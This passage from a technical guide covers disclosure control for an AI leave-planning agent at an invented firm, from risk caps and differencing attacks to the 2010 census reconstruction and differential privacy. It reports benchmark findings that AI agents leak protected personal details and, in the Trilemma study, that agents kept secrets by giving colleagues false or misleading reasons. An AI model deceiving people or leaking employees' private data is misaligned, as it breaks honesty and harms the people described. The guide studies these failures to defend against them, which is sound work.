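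A better formula is unlikely to remove this difficulty. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) concludes that no measure of disclosure risk can meet every desirable requirement at once. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) proposes maps that show several measures of risk and usefulness together. Such maps would give the department more information but make it harder to see which option was best.

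When there are several possible intruders, Duncan and colleagues recommend protecting against the worst one. The department could run its test separately for a colleague at North, a manager and a technician, and apply the cap to the highest score. It should test only for the intruders listed in its written description of the release, since even the counts might fail against an imaginary colleague who already knew nearly everything.

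A single score also counts every correct guess as equally harmful. Suppose 8 of the 40 absences were for illness, and testers who saw "dates only" correctly identified 7 of them and 4 holidays. The total of 11 would pass the cap of 12, even though the testers had identified nearly every illness. The department should therefore set separate caps by severity, such as 12 for all reasons and 2 for illness. "Dates only" would then fail the illness cap, and the department would have to coarsen the dates further or arrange some of the cover itself.

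### People whom the average hides

Even a separate cap for illness limits only the total risk, which may fall mostly on one or two people. In Shlomo's sample, intruders could expect to match about 14 per cent of records correctly. But if someone's combination of characteristics is unique in the population, a match to their record is certain to be correct, however low the average for the file.

Extra noise may not protect someone with an extreme value. Duncan and colleagues tested a survey of part-time teachers in which household incomes ranged from $2,000 to $95,200. They wanted an intruder's typical error to be at least $5,000. Moderate noise achieved this for the highest income and kept 89 per cent of the data's usefulness. No amount of noise achieved it for the lowest income, because the method replaced negative incomes with zero. An intruder who used the lowest published figure as a guess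 for the poorest household's income would therefore never be far wrong.

In *Towards a Principled Discussion of a Disclosure Avoidance Framework*, an early draft of their later paper, Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2024) note that the characteristics that make people easy to single out may also expose them to greater harm. The average is unfair to these people because everyone else's low risk hides theirs. At the invented firm, most absences might be ordinary holidays that reveal little, while a lawyer's four-month absence leads every tester to guess illness. The overall score of 11 would not show how exposed that lawyer was.

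The department should report the highest risk for any one employee alongside the total, and set a limit on it too. It can estimate an employee's risk by repeating the test with many testers or model runs and counting how often the guesses about that person's reason for absence are correct. With only one attempt per absence, it couldn't tell a lucky guess from an obvious case.

Protecting everyone as strongly as the most exposed person would remove a lot of useful detail. In the teachers' survey, Duncan and colleagues found that doubling the noise variance only for incomes above $35,000 protected a high earner and kept the data more useful than adding the same noise to every income. In the same way, the department could handle all long absences itself, whatever the reason, and let the agent arrange cover for short ones.

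### Whether usefulness can be measured in advance

A custodian can't always predict how much a treatment will reduce usefulness because, as Hawes and colleagues explain, the effect often depends on the data. For example, suppression does more damage to a table with many small counts. The custodian may therefore have to apply the treatment before measuring the loss. Hawes and colleagues add that there is no single measure of accuracy, since errors that average zero can still include a few very large ones. In the leave-planning example, a score of 96 per cent could mean that the other 4 per cent of rotas have a minor overlap or that they leave hearings without a lawyer.

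In Li and colleagues' measurements, adaptive AURA with Qwen preserved 97.5 per cent of the facts about how people used AI, but only 75 per cent of the facts about who they were. A researcher comparing occupations would therefore lose much more information than one studying only how people use AI.

Their measure also doesn't penalise false statements that a rewrite adds. The rewrite with short instructions preserved 87 per cent of the pairs, but human judges found false information in half of a sample of 16 passages, compared with 13 per cent of AURA's passages. In one case, AURA changed a speaker who was close to finishing a doctorate into one who had recently finished a project. A similar mistake in a leave record could lead the agent to cancel cover for someone who was still away.

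The department can address much of this with a pilot. It could have the agent plan past rotas, taking the same precautions with real records as in an intruder test. The pilot should use the same tools and instructions as the live system, so that the department can also see whether the agent looks elsewhere for the missing detail. The department should record what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, and could set a separate limit for missed hearings.

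A pilot can't cover requests that nobody has thought of yet. A manager might later ask the agent to plan a handover for someone returning from a long absence, and "dates only" may not be enough for that. The department should therefore begin with a small group of managers and have a person check each rota. If many rotas need correcting, it should repeat the comparison instead of quietly adding fields. Shlomo advises statistical offices to do one thorough analysis and reuse it each year if the data don't change significantly. Reusing an analysis is less safe for an agent, because a new model can change both the risk and the usefulness of releasing the same data.

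### Who should set the cap

Statistical methods can show how much useful detail would be lost under each cap on risk, but not how much risk is acceptable. Gomatam and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the decision maker. According to Shlomo, statistical offices generally have a panel of experts set different limits for public files, files released under contract and secure laboratories.

Hawes and colleagues argue that specialists in disclosure control shouldn't decide alone how much detail to release, because the decision also depends on how people will use the data and how much they will benefit. They want an agency's leaders to take responsibility for the decision after hearing from users of the data and the people the data describe. Similarly, Brookings' *Sharing more, protecting more*, which draws lessons from a project on confidential tax data, lists questions for agency leaders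 and data stewards, including how to evaluate privacy risks and how much accuracy is enough.

At the invented firm, the head of personnel should set the cap after consulting employee representatives and whoever is responsible for data protection. Managers can say how accurate the rotas need to be, but they shouldn't decide how much of their colleagues' privacy to give up for that accuracy. The analyst who runs the test can explain what 12 correct guesses out of 40 means, but has no special authority to decide whether that result is acceptable. The model's supplier shouldn't set the cap because it has a commercial interest in the agent receiving more data.

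The head of personnel should set the cap before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, someone who preferred the duration band could argue for a cap of 15 only because the band had scored 14. The firm may still change the cap later for a good reason, such as an employee's complaint or a new legal requirement, but it should record the reason and who approved the change.

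## Checking what the agent's outputs reveal

Even with a carefully reduced context, the leave-planning agent still has the names, dates and hearings it needs for its work, so it can reveal too much when it answers a question or fills in a form. The personnel department therefore needs output control as well. An output can reveal a protected fact on its own or only when a reader combines it with earlier outputs. The second kind of disclosure is harder to catch because each output looks harmless by itself.

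### Telling a model how much detail to give

The simplest output control is an instruction, such as "you may say that someone is away, but not why". *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tests how well eleven models follow such instructions. Each model received the profile of an invented person, a writing task and a limit on detail. For example, if the person comes from San Francisco, the limit might allow the model to name only the country. "From the United States" would then respect the limit, while "from San Francisco" would break it with the exact value and "from California" with an intermediate one.

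The 16,105 test cases cover place, age, race and ethnicity, and occupation. Another model acted as judge and identified the most precise value that a reader could work out from each output. With GPT-4o as the judge, an average of 10 per cent of outputs broke the limit, and 62 per cent of these violations disclosed an intermediate value, one more precise than the limit allowed but less precise than the exact value. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the violation rate was 13.7 per cent and the intermediate share was 54 per cent. The rates are therefore uncertain, but most violations disclosed an intermediate value under both judges.

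The task affected the violation rate much more than the model did. Average rates ranged from 6.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B to 13.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. But when the instruction banned any mention of occupation, the rate was 0.2 per cent for recommending productivity habits and 68.7 per cent for describing the person's professional background. When a task called for restricted information, the models rarely pointed out the conflict and often disclosed the information.

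In 82 per cent of violations, the output let a reader infer the value without stating it. For example, one model was not allowed to mention that a person was a special-education teacher, but it wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs", which identifies the job just as well. A search for the exact value missed 81.5 per cent of all violations. Similarly, if the personnel department searched the agent's answers for words like "medical" and "illness", it would miss "she is coming back on reduced hours once occupational health agrees".

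A stricter limit on occupation was also harder to follow. For profiles that gave an exact job, the violation rate was 15.7 per cent when models could name a group of similar roles, 24.6 per cent when they could name only a broader field, and 35.6 per cent when they could name only the economic sector. Part of this rise is automatic, because an answer that names the field breaks the sector limit but not the looser ones. But the wording of the limit must also have changed what the models wrote, because the rate under a complete ban was lower, at 30.8 per cent, even though any answer that breaks the sector limit would also break a complete ban.

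These results give some support to coarsening data before the agent sees it. An agent with only "unavailable" in its calendar can't copy out "infusion, 10 am". But Fujita and colleagues tested only models that held the full profile, and most violations came from facts other than the protected value, such as a person's duties or length of career. Those facts would remain if a custodian coarsened only the protected value. The department should therefore coarsen them too, though this experiment doesn't show that doing so would prevent every violation.

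A limit on detail also doesn't specify whether a model should mention the subject at all. On tasks that had nothing to do with the protected attribute, 26 per cent of outputs revealed something about it. The leave planner might obey a ban on naming illnesses but still tell a manager who asked only about next week's rota that somebody was on medical leave.

### When someone asks for a reason

Strict instructions can protect a secret but make an agent less honest. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a workplace where AI agents divide up a team's tasks on the employees' behalf. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have told friends in private messages that they avoid a colleague, Bob, because of harassment and sexist comments. One of them has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Alice's agent can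 disclose the real reason, give a misleading one, decline to explain, or accept the task with Bob.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times at each of three levels of instruction. At each level, 140 agents acted for Alice or Carol. When the instructions didn't mention confidentiality, about 71 per cent of the agents revealed that their employee was avoiding Bob. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29 per cent, and a stronger, more specific one reduced it to 1 per cent.

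Many agents kept the secret by misleading their colleagues, so the instructions were less successful than they looked. Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that she was better suited to the other task. Most of the discussions also ended without a valid division of the work.

The scenario makes honesty unusually difficult because Taraz and colleagues deliberately closed off other ways to resolve the conflict. The leave planner has an easier option, which is to tell every manager that it doesn't give reasons for absence. The department should write this reply into the agent's instructions and check its answers for truth as well as confidentiality. A check for medical facts alone would miss a false answer such as "she is on a training course", and a manager might then ask the absent lawyer about the course.

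### Different detail for different readers

The right amount of detail depends on who is asking. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) calls this graduated disclosure. In its tests, a model receives a full record and the user's role, and must answer with only as much detail as that role permits. The invented company records have eight layers of sensitivity, and users have one of four roles, from intern to executive. If asked about quarterly performance, the model should describe revenue trends to an analyst, but can also tell an executive about profit targets and planned acquisitions.

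With the policy written into its instructions, Qwen-2.5-14B disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 46.5 per cent of its answers. Srivastav and colleagues then trained it with rewards for giving each role the right level of detail and penalties for leaks, including paraphrases and rounded figures. The leak rate fell to 6.3 per cent, and the share of correct answers rose from 89.6 to 96.4 per cent. The method was less reliable on clinical records, where it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate only from 45.2 to 38.4 per cent. Filtering an untrained model's finished answers worked less well than training.

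This approach assumes that the system has identified the user's role correctly and that the roles are nested, so that each one may see everything the role below it may see. A firm's roles often overlap instead. The head of Legal needs to know which hearings to reassign but not how much sick pay the absent lawyer receives, while a payroll clerk needs to know the sick pay but not the hearings. The trained model still reads everything, so any failure can expose the most sensitive layer. Where the department can sort its data by role, it would be safer to build a separate context for each role and let the agent answer from that.

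### What the agent puts into its tool calls

A manager might never see what an agent enters into a form. *ToolMinimize* measured how much unnecessary personal information three 2024 models put into tool calls like this when nobody was attacking them. The test used 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81 and 88 per cent of the calls contained sensitive details that the tool did not need. For instance, all three models titled a calendar event "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman" when "Appointment" would have been enough.

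Instructions to share as little as possible reduced the proportion of such calls to between 36 and 76 per cent, depending on the model. The test was small and newer models may do better, but other evidence also suggests that instructions alone are too weak. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that, even under the strictest privacy rule, newer models disclosed protected details in 26.7 per cent of sessions when documents put pressure on them to do so.

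Software that rewrites these calls must first recognise the sensitive detail. The basic detector in ToolMinimize found only 43 per cent of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 70 per cent of locations. The department could avoid this problem on the staffing company's booking form by letting the agent fill in only the post and dates. A member of staff can fill in the notes field when a booking needs it.

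### Answers that are safe only separately

Two permitted answers can together reveal a forbidden one. Suppose the department's software withholds any medical-leave count below five. A manager can still ask for the count for all of Legal, which is 9, and the count for Legal at South, which is 8, then subtract to get the withheld count of 1 for Legal at North. Statisticians call this method differencing.

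The software also has to refuse questions about nearly everyone. Otherwise a manager could ask for the total, 48, and then for everyone except Legal at North, 47, and subtract to get the figure for Legal at North. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in 1979 that refusing questions about very small and very large groups is still not enough. They described a *tracker*, a larger group that someone can combine with a forbidden group so that the database will answer.

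For example, suppose 22 of the people on medical leave are women and 26 are men. The manager asks for two counts:

- women, together with anyone in Legal at North
- men, together with anyone in Legal at North

The answers are 22 and 27 if the lawyer is a woman, and 23 and 26 if the lawyer is a man. Either way they add up to 49, one more than the total of 48, so one person in Legal at North must be on medical leave. The method works because the two questions together count everyone once and the small group a second time. A manager who has found one tracker can use it for any other small group.

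Users of older databases had to write such questions in a formal query language. An agent accepts them in ordinary English and may do the subtraction itself. A manager comparing sites for a budget could also receive two revealing counts by accident.

*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* points out that complementary suppression can fail in a similar way when an office protects two sets of tables separately. The department therefore also has to check the agent's answers against its own reports, including the table it sends to the insurer.

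### Refusals that give the answer away

Refusing only small counts reveals that a count is small, just as hiding only small cells in a table does. This can also happen when the software checks new questions against earlier answers. Suppose a manager already knows that 18 people in Engineering are on medical leave and asks how many of them work at North. The software looks up the true counts, 7 at North and 11 at South, and answers because both are at least five. If the counts had been 2 and 16, it would have refused, and a manager who knows the rule could have concluded that fewer than five of the 18 work at one of the sites.

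Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as a solution in 2005. The auditor, the program that decides whether to answer, uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the confidential data. It refuses if the new answer would disclose too much for at least one possible set of data consistent with the earlier answers. The asker has the same information and could have predicted the refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing new.

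This protection makes the auditor refuse many questions that would be safe to answer. The total of 18 for Engineering is consistent with 2 people at North and 16 at South, so the auditor has to refuse the manager's question even though the true counts are safe. Any department's total could include a small count at one site, so once a manager knew the total, the software could never break it down by site. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim also describe a looser rule that allows small changes in what the asker can infer, but it requires assumptions about which values are likely.

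For the leave planner, the department could get much of the benefit by fixing a list of permitted figures in advance. If the list contained only the counts for the merged departments, the agent would refuse every other medical-leave count, so its refusals would not depend on the current data. The department would still have to check that nobody could combine the permitted figures to work out a small count.

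### Rebuilding whole records from answers

Someone who can ask enough questions may recover everyone's data, not just one small count. Suppose four lawyers, A, B, C and D, are away, and a manager asks how many in each group of three are on medical leave:

| Group | On medical leave |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| A, B and D | 2 |
| A, C and D | 1 |
| B, C and D | 1 |

No single answer shows whether a particular lawyer is on medical leave. But the answers add up to 6, and each lawyer appears in three groups, so two of the four must be on medical leave. Both are in the first group, so D is not on leave. Both are also in the second group, so C is not on leave either, which leaves A and B.

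In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that inexact answers do not necessarily prevent this. Suppose someone can ask about every possible group, and each answer is within *E* of the truth. They look for any list of people on medical leave that fits all the answers to within *E*. For every group, the count from that list is within 2*E* of the true count. In the group of people whom the list wrongly includes, the list's count is the size of the group and the true count is zero, so the group has at most 2*E* people. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly leaves out at most 2*E* people, so it contains at most 4*E* mistakes in total. In a firm with 200 employees, answers that were always within 2 of the truth would allow at most eight mistakes.

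Nobody could ask about every possible group of 200 people, because there are far too many. Dinur and Nissim therefore also proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, an attacker can recover almost everyone's data by asking about a manageable number of randomly chosen groups. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) draws the lesson that an agency can publish only a limited number of statistics before it puts the underlying records at risk. Privacy budgets are a formal way to track the combined risk of many releases.

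### The attack on the 2010 census

The U.S. Census Bureau's simulated attack on its own tables is the best-documented large example. The Bureau published about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for blocks with an average of 29 residents. Like each answer about the four lawyers, each statistic limits which sets of individual records are possible. A Bureau team used a small part of the tables to rebuild a record of every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

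According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, 91.8 per cent of the rebuilt records matched the confidential ones on all five characteristics when most adult ages were grouped into narrow bands. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, which the Bureau's record swapping was mainly meant to protect, 74.0 per cent still matched.

The rebuilt records had no names, so the team tried to match them with files that did. The results depended heavily on the quality of those files:

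| File used to find names | People correctly identified | Share of matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 24.8% | 41.2% |
| The Bureau's confidential census file | 75.5% | 77.8% |

The second row approximates an attacker with almost perfect outside information. The first row is more realistic, though the Bureau says better commercial databases already existed in 2010.

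Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, so an attacker couldn't know which one was right. This objection is serious wherever several reconstructions are possible. But *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) identifies 97 million people whose records an attacker could rebuild exactly and with certainty from the tables alone. They include everyone in 70 per cent of census blocks.

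Another objection is that the attack's success rate overstates how much the release revealed. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that ordinary statistical inference can produce similar results. It cites a 2021 simulation in which Ruggles and Van Riper generated records at random from national statistics and did roughly as well as the attack. This is also the reason to subtract the correct guesses that testers could have made without a release.

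The objection is weaker for people who differ from their neighbours. The team looked at residents who were the only person of their sex and age in their block and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. Guessing the most common one would always be wrong for these people. When the attack found a match for them in the commercial databases, it was correct 89.2 per cent of the time. The overall rates therefore overstate how much the attack improves on guessing for most people, but the attack could reveal a great deal about the people most likely to stand out.

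The same problem can arise at the invented firm, even though it will never publish billions of figures. Only 48 of its employees are on medical leave, and a few managers could easily ask the agent more than 48 questions in a year.

### When several agents each hold part of the data

A firm might give its personnel, payroll and travel records to separate agents so that none of them sees everything. Someone who can question all three could still combine their answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios. In one example, different agents hold customers' names, their purchases and their insurance claims. Together, the answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor himself for one.

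Patil and colleagues gave the asking agent a correct plan for combining the answers, so the experiment estimates leakage in a near-worst case. They also included harmless questions that required several agents' answers, to check whether a defence would block useful work. This table shows five of the defences. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the defence prevented the inference, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the asking agent got the right answer.

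| What the agents consider before answering | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own data | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also a list of dangerous combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also the earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also an estimate of what the asker knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
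| A shared history, with a veto for every agent | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

A record of earlier questions helped GPT-5 considerably but made Qwen3-32B slightly worse, so a log is not enough if the model can't reason well about it. Asking the agents to estimate what the asker already knew improved protection for all three models but also made them block more harmless questions. In the last defence, the agents pooled their histories of questions and answers, though not their underlying data, and any one of them could block an answer. This stopped the sensitive inference in all but 10 to 14 per cent of the sensitive scenarios, and it allowed slightly more harmless answers than when the agents considered only their own data.

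Agents can also work in a chain, with each passing its result to the next. The leave planner might summarise an absence for a booking agent, which then writes to the staffing company. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, argue that a limit on each agent does not guarantee the same limit for the whole chain. Suppose each agent's output may carry at most an amount *L* of information about the confidential data that only that agent holds. For a chain of *N* agents, they prove that the final output carries at most:

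(2ᴺ − 1) × *L*

For five agents, this is 31 times the limit for one. This is only an upper bound, so actual leakage may grow more slowly. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound under the same assumptions. Each agent adds at most *L* about its own data, and processing a message can't add information about the data that earlier agents held. The total is at most *N* × *L*, which for five agents is five times the individual limit. A chain can still leak more than any one agent is allowed to, so the firm needs a limit for the whole chain.

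In experiments with chains of LLaMA-7B agents answering medical questions, average measured leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. An attacker failed to infer the confidential data in 42 per cent of attempts with two agents but in only 21 per cent with five, even though the fourth agent's job was to rewrite text for privacy and the fifth checked whether the result complied with the rules. Training the agents to pass on less confidential information raised the attacker's failure rate in the five-agent chain to 70 per cent. The personnel department should therefore test a checking agent as part of the whole chain before relying on it.

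### Long conversations and stored memories

Leakage can also build up when the same two agents keep talking. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of invented people, averaging 147 personal details each. Two agents then discussed a task, such as negotiating with a landlord, in which only some details were appropriate to share. Leakage was up to three times as high after six turns as after one.

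Some increase was inevitable, because the measure counts every inappropriate detail that an agent reveals anywhere in the conversation. But a reader accumulates information in the same way, so this is the relevant measure for a custodian. Models that shared more of the details the task required also tended to share more inappropriate ones. Qwen3 4B Instruct shared 45.6 per cent of the required details and 4.7 per cent of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5 and 0.8 per cent.

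Starting a new session does not reset what a reader knows, because a manager may remember a conversation after the agent has deleted its record. If the agent deletes its memories to protect employees, the department needs a separate record of what the agent has told people.

### A procedure for checking new answers

The department can now design a check that takes earlier answers into account. Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure, though the shared history that Patil and colleagues tested is close to its central part.

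The department starts with what each reader may already know, most of which is listed in its description of the release. It should settle these assumptions before looking at any particular answer. Otherwise, it would be tempted to assume that a reader knew less whenever an answer was useful.

It then logs everything the agent releases to each reader, including answers, calendar entries, forms and messages. The log should also include the department's own reports. Managers who regularly talk to each other should share one log, because they can divide their questions between them. A shared log is safer, but one manager's questions may prevent the agent from answering another's.

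Before the agent sends an answer, software outside the agent compares it with the log. For a count, the software can calculate the smallest and largest values that each protected cell could have, given everything the reader has received. Statisticians use the same calculation to check hidden cells in a table. Because a refusal can reveal information about the protected counts, the software should either permit only figures on a fixed list or decide what to refuse without using those counts.

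Text needs a version of the intruder test. A separate model tries to infer the reason for an absence from the reader's log and assumed knowledge, first without the new answer and then with it. If the answer makes the correct reason much easier to infer, the software holds it back. Suppose the log for the head of Legal looks like this:

| Date | Released or proposed | What the head of Legal could infer |
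|---|---|---|
| 2 March | "Away until 30 June" | A long absence, for an unknown reason |
| 9 March | "Please reassign all hearings until July" | Little that is new |
| 16 March | Proposed: "The return date depends on occupational health" | The absence is probably medical |

The software would stop the third message, and the agent could write "I can't confirm the return date yet" instead. The agent should use the same wording for any uncertain return date, so that the wording does not become a clue. As in any intruder test, the separate model should be as capable as possible and run somewhere the department has approved.

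When a result is too close to the limit for software to decide, a member of the personnel department should review the proposed answer together with the log, because the answer alone may look harmless. But if only questions about medical absences go to a person, managers will learn that a slow reply means illness. The department should therefore review whole types of question, such as every question about the return date of someone who has been away for more than a month.

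This log is sensitive, like the agent's other logs, so only the checking software and the few people who review answers should have access. But the department can't delete it as quickly as the others, because the software needs the earlier answers for as long as readers may remember them and the reason for an absence could still harm the employee.

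## Differential privacy: what a formal limit can and cannot do for an agent

The personnel department's check on new answers depends on guessing what each reader already knows, and a wrong guess can expose an employee. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, whatever else the reader knows, so it does not require this guess. To achieve this, the custodian has to add random errors, which distort answers most when they concern only a few people.

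### The definition

The definition comes from a 2006 paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues. It compares two versions of a dataset, *x* and *x*′, that differ in one person's record. For example, Ana, a lawyer at North, might be on medical leave in one version and at work in the other. Let *M* be a procedure, partly random, that turns a dataset into an output. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs:

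Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *S*]

Here *e* is about 2.718. If epsilon (ε) is 0, Ana's record has no effect on the output. If epsilon is 1, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely with one version of her record as with the other, so an answer can multiply a reader's odds that Ana is on medical leave by at most 2.7. A colleague who thought the probability was 60 per cent could raise it to about 80 per cent at most.

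A later version of the paper compares datasets with and without a person's record. Changing a record is equivalent to removing it and adding another, so an epsilon of 1 in the later version can correspond to an epsilon of 2 in the original. Two products advertised with the same epsilon may therefore offer different protection.

Dalenius compared what a reader knows with and without a release. Differential privacy instead compares the release with and without one person's data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study linking smoking to lung disease. Anyone who knows that Alice smokes can conclude from the study that she is at higher risk, but they could reach the same conclusion even if she had not taken part. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences, which is how it avoids the impossibility result for Dalenius's goal.

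### Adding noise to a count

The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the question, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. A count of people on medical leave has a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random error whose probability falls off exponentially on either side of zero, with a scale of:

sensitivity ÷ ε

For one count at epsilon 1, the scale is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The error exceeds *t* in either direction with probability *e*⁻ᵗ, so it exceeds 3 about 5 per cent of the time. Sales at North, with a true count of 12, would usually come out between 9 and 15, which might be good enough for a budget. Legal at North, with a true count of 1, might come out as 2.3 or −0.4.

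Suppose a colleague has seen one empty desk in Legal and thinks medical leave and a holiday are equally likely. The colleague's best strategy is to guess medical leave if the noisy count is above 0.5 and a holiday otherwise, which would be right about 70 per cent of the time. The noise offers some protection, but it makes the count useless for planning.

The department can release the whole table at epsilon 1, because each person on medical leave appears in only one of its six inner cells. It adds separate noise of scale 1 to each cell and calculates the totals from the noisy counts.

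Sums of money are harder to protect. If one person can receive up to £30,000 in sick pay, the noise at epsilon 1 has a standard deviation of about £42,000. That is more than the £33,000 total for the three employees in the earlier example.

### Later processing and repeated questions

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output, as long as they don't go back to the data. If the agent receives only a noisy count, it can round the count, email it or store it in memory, and the epsilon stays the same. This helps when an agent has many output channels, because the department does not have to check each one for the exact count. The advantage disappears if the agent can also open the absence records, since the guarantee does not cover anything it writes from them.

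Under a rule called composition, the epsilons of separate answers add up, even when someone chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. If a manager asks for the same count 100 times and gets fresh noise each time at epsilon 1, the total epsilon is 100. The average of the answers has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the manager can round it to the true count. The software should therefore save its first answer and repeat it, which uses no extra epsilon. It also has to recognise that "off sick in Legal" and "on medical leave in Legal" are the same question.

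Noise also protects against differencing. The medical-leave counts for North with and without Legal differ by 1. If each count gets independent noise at epsilon 1, the difference between the noisy counts has a standard deviation of 2, so a manager who subtracts one from the other can't tell whether anyone in Legal there is on medical leave.

*Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) describes a database manager who sets a privacy budget, a maximum total epsilon for a period, and stops answering when it runs out. With a budget of 5 and an epsilon of 0.5 per answer, the agent could ask ten questions. If the department instead wanted 100 answers within a total of 1, each would have an epsilon of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 141, almost three times the number of people at the firm who are on medical leave (48).

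A custodian can get more answers from a budget by accepting a small probability, delta (δ), that the limit fails. By a standard formula, 100 answers at epsilon 0.1 each have a total epsilon of about 6.3 instead of 10 if delta is one in a million. But delta has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise, a procedure that always published one randomly chosen employee's full record could qualify as differentially private, because each employee's chance of exposure would be small.

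### The limit on answers about one person

Suppose the agent has to say whether Ana is on leave, and let *p* be the probability that it answers correctly, whichever is true. If she is on leave, it says "yes" with probability *p*. If she isn't, it says "yes" with probability 1 − *p*. By the definition, *p* can be at most *e*ᵋ times 1 − *p*, so:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ≤ *e*ᵋ

| Epsilon | Most an answer can multiply a reader's odds | Highest accuracy about Ana | Typical error in one count |
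|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 14.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 20 | 95.3% | 0.47 |
| 4.6 | 99 | 99.0% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.14 |

A better algorithm can't get around this limit, because it follows from the definition. Randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, reaches it exactly. Each person gives the true answer with probability *e*ᵋ ÷ (*e*ᵋ + 1) and the false one otherwise. At epsilon 1, 73 per cent of the answers are true. That is enough to estimate how many people in a large group have done something, but not enough to act on any one person's answer.

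The limit is tighter when there are more possible answers. If Ana could return on any of 30 dates, then by the same reasoning an agent would have at most an 8.6 per cent chance of naming the right one at epsilon 1. To be right 99 per cent of the time, it would need an epsilon of about 8.

Differential privacy therefore suits questions about groups, but it conflicts with tasks that require acting on one person's data. The department can give the agent Ana's exact dates and add noise only to the statistics. The guarantee would then cover the statistics but not what the dates reveal about her health.

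### Where a custodian can apply it

The same epsilon can protect very different things, depending on where the custodian adds the noise.

| Where the noise goes | Whose data it protects | What one epsilon covers |
|---|---|---|
| Query tool that returns counts | Everyone in the records | One answer, or one table in which each person appears once |
| Examples in a prompt | The person behind each example | One example record |
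| Retrieval over many people's documents | The person whom a document concerns | One document, for one question or for a whole series |
| Synthetic text | The people whose texts the generator used | One source text, for every later use of the synthetic set |
| Word-by-word rewriting | The writer or subject of a text | Usually one word, so the total grows with the length |

For the leave planner, differential privacy fits most naturally in a query tool. The department's software would run the agent's queries, add noise to each count, deduct the privacy loss from the budget, and return only the noisy counts.

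### Private examples in a prompt

Suppose the department wants the agent to sort leave requests by type, using some past requests as examples. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (Bhusal, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to create artificial examples for this purpose. A model reads each private record in a batch separately and scores every possible next word. The software caps the scores to limit each record's influence, averages them, and blends in the scores of a model that has seen no private data. It then picks the next word at random, favouring higher scores. The agent can use the finished examples any number of times without further loss of privacy.

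They tested the method with a small model, Gemma 1.1 2B, and gave it four examples for each task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | Four real examples | Synthetic, epsilon 1 | Synthetic, no privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 24.8 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 12.0 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 81.8 |
| Types of question | 28.4 | 34.9 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
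| Film genres | 29.6 | 56.0 | 47.2 | 58.2 |
| Film directors | 28.8 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 87.1 |

Privacy reduced accuracy only slightly on most of these tasks, and the synthetic examples at epsilon 1 beat the real ones on three of the five. One likely reason is that the examples only have to show the model what a task looks like, and a past leave request can do that without revealing who wrote it.

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It tests a method that uses 2,600 private conversations between patients and doctors to help a model answer 100 medical questions. The method groups similar draft answers, adds noise to the groups, and uses public examples to choose a final answer. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

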